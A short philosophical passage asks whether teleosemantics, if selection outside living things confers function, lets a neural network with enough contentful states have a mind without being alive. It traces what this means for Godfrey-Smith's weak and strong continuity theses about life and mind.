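If selection outside living things can also confer functions, teleosemantics does not support Godfrey-Smith's weak thesis, and a network with original content might refute it. A single state representing a cup's position would probably not refute it, since that would not show that the network had a mind. But if a network had enough contentful states, connected in the right ways, to have beliefs, it would have a mind without being alive.

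Weak continuity would then be false, and so would the version of strong continuity that implies it. The other version of strong continuity could still be true, since life and mind might share a pattern of organisation. But if "weak continuity" meant only that minds arose from the capacities of living things, the network would not be a counterexample to it.
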